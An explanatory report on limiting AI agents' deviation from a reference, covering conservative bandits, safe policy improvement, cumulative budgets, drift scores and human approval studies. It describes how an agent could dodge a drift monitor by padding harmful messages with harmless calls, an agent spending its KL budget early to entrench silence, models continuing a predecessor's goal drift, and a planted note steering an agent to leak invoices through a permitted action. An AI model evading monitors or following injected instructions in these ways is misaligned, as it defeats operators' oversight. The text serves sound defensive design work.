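A tighter limit makes an agent wait, ask or give up more often. Loosening it lets through more justified exceptions, but also more harmful actions. The size of each drawback depends on how good the reference is.

Suppose fair prices for the spare part follow a normal distribution around the company's reference price, with a standard deviation of 2 percent. A limit of 5 percent then blocks 0.6 percent of fair offers. If the reference is less accurate and fair prices have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the same limit blocks 16 percent of them. To get back to 0.6 percent, the company would have to raise the limit to 12.5 percent, and the agent could then overpay by 12 percent when the reference is right.

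A designer who doesn't know in advance how good the alternatives to the reference are can let the allowance change with experience.

### An allowance the agent has to earn

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, and sees only the reward of the option it chose. It has to try options to find the best one, and some will turn out to be bad. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. They require that after every round:

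learner's total reward ≥ (1 − α) × baseline's total reward over the same rounds

The learner's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. Suppose the baseline earns 1 per round and α is 0.1. Each baseline round adds 0.1 to the budget, and each round that earns nothing uses up 0.9. After 100 baseline rounds, the budget is 10, which is enough for 11 rounds that earn nothing. The learner's total is then still 100, and the rule requires 0.9 × 111 = 99.9. A twelfth such round would raise the requirement to 100.8, which is more than the learner has earned. Rounds that earn 0.8 use up only 0.1 each, so the same budget is enough for 100 of them.

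Wu and colleagues' algorithm uses confidence intervals because the learner doesn't know what each option is worth. In each round, the algorithm selects the option with the highest plausible reward and calculates the lowest plausible budget that would be left after trying it. If that budget is negative, the learner plays the baseline instead. In the example, the learner has to play the baseline nine times before it can try an untested option once. The designer chooses the probability, such as 99 percent, that the learner meets the requirement after every round.

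This protection slows learning. With K alternatives and a baseline that earns μ₀ per round on average, the learner misses extra reward of at most the order of K/(α × μ₀), multiplied by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. Halving α doubles this bound. Wu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to K/(α × μ₀). The loss from a tight limit stays small if the baseline is nearly the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse, but it is larger if the baseline is poor.

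The company may not know its baseline's average reward either. Suppose the learner has played the baseline 80 times and is about to make its 20th experiment. After these 100 rounds, its total reward must be at least what 90 baseline rounds would earn. The 80 baseline rounds count towards this, so the 20 experiments together must earn at least as much as 10 baseline rounds. If the baseline's average reward could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, the algorithm uses 0.55, because that sets the strictest requirement. It allows the experiment only if the lowest plausible total for all 20 is at least 5.5. The proven bound on the missed reward is only slightly worse than when the baseline's average reward is known.

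These guarantees apply to average rewards, so bad luck can make the actual total lower. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead applies its guarantee to the rewards the learner actually receives, for use in fields such as health care and investment. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when an agent's actions change its surroundings, returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget at once, for instance if an experiment has left the agent in a bad position.

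A budget that accumulates can also become dangerously large. After 10,000 baseline rounds, the same rule allows 1,111 worthless rounds in a row. A website can recover from a bad week, but an agent with a long, clean record could use its accumulated budget on a single ruinous action. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the limit to each round separately, so each action's expected reward must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. That rule never permits a worthless action, however long the agent has behaved well. It also prevents the agent from testing an option until it has good evidence that the option is nearly as good as the baseline.

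### An allowance that grows with evidence

Sometimes the company has only past records and can't experiment. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes how to learn a better policy from such records with little risk of getting a worse one. The method, SPIBB, counts how often the records contain each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold.

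Suppose the company has records of 100 orders and sets the threshold at 20:

| Supplier | Buyer's probability | Orders on record | Average saving | Highest average wins | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30 | 6 | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| C | 15% | 15 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| D | 5% | 5 | 12 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Supplier D has the highest average saving, but with only five orders, that could easily be luck. SPIBB therefore keeps using D exactly as often as the buyer did. Once the company has 1,000 orders in the same proportions, 50 will be from D, and the agent may send D every order if its average saving is still the highest. The relaxed version may reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it, so it drops supplier C. There is no proof that this version is safe, although it was usually safer and better in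 the experiments.

The proof for the original version has limited practical use because it requires very large thresholds. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's formula requires about 8 million records of every move in every square to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a loss of at most 0.1. In the experiments, thresholds of 10 or 20 were usually enough.

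Laroche and colleagues repeated each of their small experiments 100,000 times with new data and looked at the worst 1 percent of results. On the grid, ordinary learning sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them. They also generated random environments with baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline and little data, SPIBB was too cautious, and ordinary learning was safe and performed better. With a very good baseline, only the two SPIBB versions stayed safe, within the small loss that the theory allows.

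SPIBB requires the baseline policy's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for when the designer has to estimate them from the records.

### How permitted steps add up

A limit on each step does little to limit the total if the reference moves with the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay up to 5 percent more than the last price it paid, starting from 100. It can pay 105, then 110.25, and by the 15th purchase 207.89, more than double the starting price, without ever breaking the rule. Using the average of the last five prices as the reference slows the rise, but the price can still double in about 40 purchases.

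A language model's reference policy has the same weakness when developers reset it, and so does a stepwise inaction baseline, under which each change becomes the new normal. People can also change the limit itself, as Citigroup's staff did when they raised a threshold from 5 to 15 percent.

A fixed anchor prevents drift but eventually goes out of date. A lifetime budget is a compromise that lets the reference move while capping the total movement until a person renews the budget. In this table, the budget lets the percentage increases add up to 20, and the price ends highest if the agent spreads them evenly over the 15 purchases:

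| Rule | Highest possible price after 15 purchases | If the fair price gradually rises to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor: 5 percent above 100 | 105 | The agent can't buy once the price passes 105 |
| Moving anchor: 5 percent above the last price | 207.89 | The agent keeps buying |
| Moving anchor with a lifetime budget | 121.98 | The agent keeps buying up to about 122, then needs approval |

A budget that renews automatically gives weaker protection than one that does not. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent with caps of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three $90 purchases each stay under the purchase cap but add up to $270, so the company needs software that keeps a running total to enforce the daily cap. Because that cap renews each day, the agent can spend $91,250 in a year without breaking it.

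For probabilities of actions, the chain rule of KL divergence gives the total exactly:

KL(whole sequence) = KL(step 1) + average KL(step 2) + … + average KL(step T)

The average at each step is over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. The factory agent that slightly favored smaller orders deviated from the buyer by about 0.02 nats a day, or 2 nats over 100 days.

A small daily allowance can therefore permit a large total risk. Suppose the reference causes a disaster once in a million days. With an allowance of 0.02 nats a day, an optimizer that favors the disaster can raise its probability to 0.29 percent each day. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one disaster reaches 25 percent, compared with 0.01 percent under the reference.

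A lifetime KL budget caps the agent's total deviation but doesn't control when the agent uses it. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the agent used much of its budget early to establish a pattern of silence, and maintaining that pattern then used little more of the budget. A designer can guard against this by combining a lifetime budget with a limit on each step.

The designer also has to decide what the budget counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A budget of 100 actions would have allowed both mistakes, yet an agent that had to repeat failed but harmless lookups would quickly use it up. It would be more useful to count external changes and give more weight to those that can't be undone.

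When several agents share a budget, someone has to decide which of them stops first. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a cap on the expected number of violations across a fleet, but does not specify which tasks to end when the fleet reaches the cap.

### Deviation that no rule detects

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, proposes measuring an agent's total drift against a fixed record of how it behaved when its operators first approved it. The record comes from the agent's first 50 steps and never changes. The deviation score is:

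score = 0.40 × change in tools + 0.35 × average risk + 0.25 × change in delegation

The change in tools is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent's current and original mixes of tools. This divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that stays between 0 and 1. The average risk uses ratings the operator assigns in advance, such as 0.10 for reading data and 0.60 for sending a message. The change in delegation compares how many levels deep the agent delegates tasks with the original depth, up to a maximum of 1. Fernandez then smooths the score, giving each new value a weight of 15 percent.

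In one simulated run, low-risk tools fell from 72 to 26 percent of the agent's calls while medium-risk tools rose from 20 to 70 percent. The divergence was 0.243 and the average risk 0.347, and delegation didn't change, so the unsmoothed score was:

0.40 × 0.243 + 0.35 × 0.347 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.219

Fernandez tested three scripted changes that began at step 50 and continued to step 300:

| Scripted change | Final score | First step with a score of 0.20 | Rule violations |
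|---|---|---|---|
| More medium-risk tools | 0.217 | 256 | 0 |
| Deeper delegation | 0.389 | 130 | 0 |
| More medium-risk and high-risk tools | 0.213 | 258 | 0 |

The agent could not have broken the rules in these runs. They banned two tools that the agent didn't have, and they capped delegation at 10 levels when the script stopped at 5. The zero violation counts therefore illustrate the problem but don't show how often real rules miss drift. In a later test on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the score reached 0.34 on average, again with no violations. A script chose the tools there too, so the paper has no results for a live language model.

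The paper's main theorem assumes that rules judge each action separately against a fixed list. It follows almost directly that the absence of alarms can't distinguish an acceptable history from a drifted one if neither breaks a rule. Fernandez knows of no practical enforcement system that violates this assumption, but a daily spending cap does, and so does Soteria's monitor, which tests its rules on the full record of calls. The guarantee that the score will detect drift also assumes that behavior changes gradually, which may not hold if a malicious message suddenly redirects the agent.

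A detector with a moving reference, which compared the agent's recent mix of tools with its accumulated history, reached a score of 0.388 in the first scenario. The score then fell to 0.270 as the drifted behavior became part of that history. The fixed-reference score was 0.217, but the two scales aren't comparable. The fall in the moving-reference score supports the claim that such a detector becomes less sensitive over time, but the runs ended while it could still detect the drift.

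The score has two limitations. Its risk term measures the current level of risk rather than any change, so an agent that never altered its original behaviour would still score about 0.08. Fernandez also acknowledges that an agent could evade detection by trying to keep its score low while it drifts. For example, if sending messages made up 6 percent of its original calls, it could send 30 harmful messages and add 470 harmless calls to other tools to keep the proportion at 6 percent. The score records which tools the agent uses, but not what the messages say or who receives them.

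### Do language-model agents drift in practice?

Experiments with real models suggest that drift depends heavily on what is already in the agent's history. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents in a simulated stock market to maximize profit, then pressured them with news and messages to favor companies with low emissions. They measured drift at each step as:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

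If an agent invests 80 percent of its budget in line with the goal and 20 percent against it, its drift is 0.2. GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the drift of seven newer model versions from 2025 stayed close to zero.

The researchers then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before answering resisted it better, and GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted it consistently across the experiments. A model that looks stable from a clean start can therefore still continue a predecessor's errors, which matters when operators replace an agent partway through a task.

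In another test, the agents had to minimize emissions for 32 steps and then return to maximizing profit. Several models that took over after the switch invested new money correctly but didn't sell the environmental stocks already in the portfolio. A monitor that compared only new trades with the goal would have missed this.

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found that drift can level off rather than worsen with every turn. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1 at each turn of short conversations. The KL divergence per turn fluctuated around a stable level, and reminders of the goal reduced the estimated level for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 20.4 to 17.6. But by the chain rule, the total divergence still grows with every turn, even if the divergence per turn is steady. Some of the measured divergence reflects ordinary differences between the models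 and GPT-4.1, which would exist without drift.

Agents behave less predictably in longer runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business, with some runs exceeding 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of failures from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the model's context was. An allowance based on average drift would therefore miss the most serious failures.

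Some published forecasts of drift look more precise than the evidence allows. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 percent, but the figures come from simulated workflows, so an operator can't use them to decide how often to renew a budget. *Emergence World* (2026) treats it as an open question whether behavior observed in short tests lasts through weeks of continuous operation.

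### Approving a total instead of a step

When an agent exhausts its lifetime budget and asks for more, whoever decides needs to know the combined effect of its earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy individual invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The request seems harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary.

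The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject such requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the next action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
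| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether stating the combined effect works better than showing the full log, because the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.
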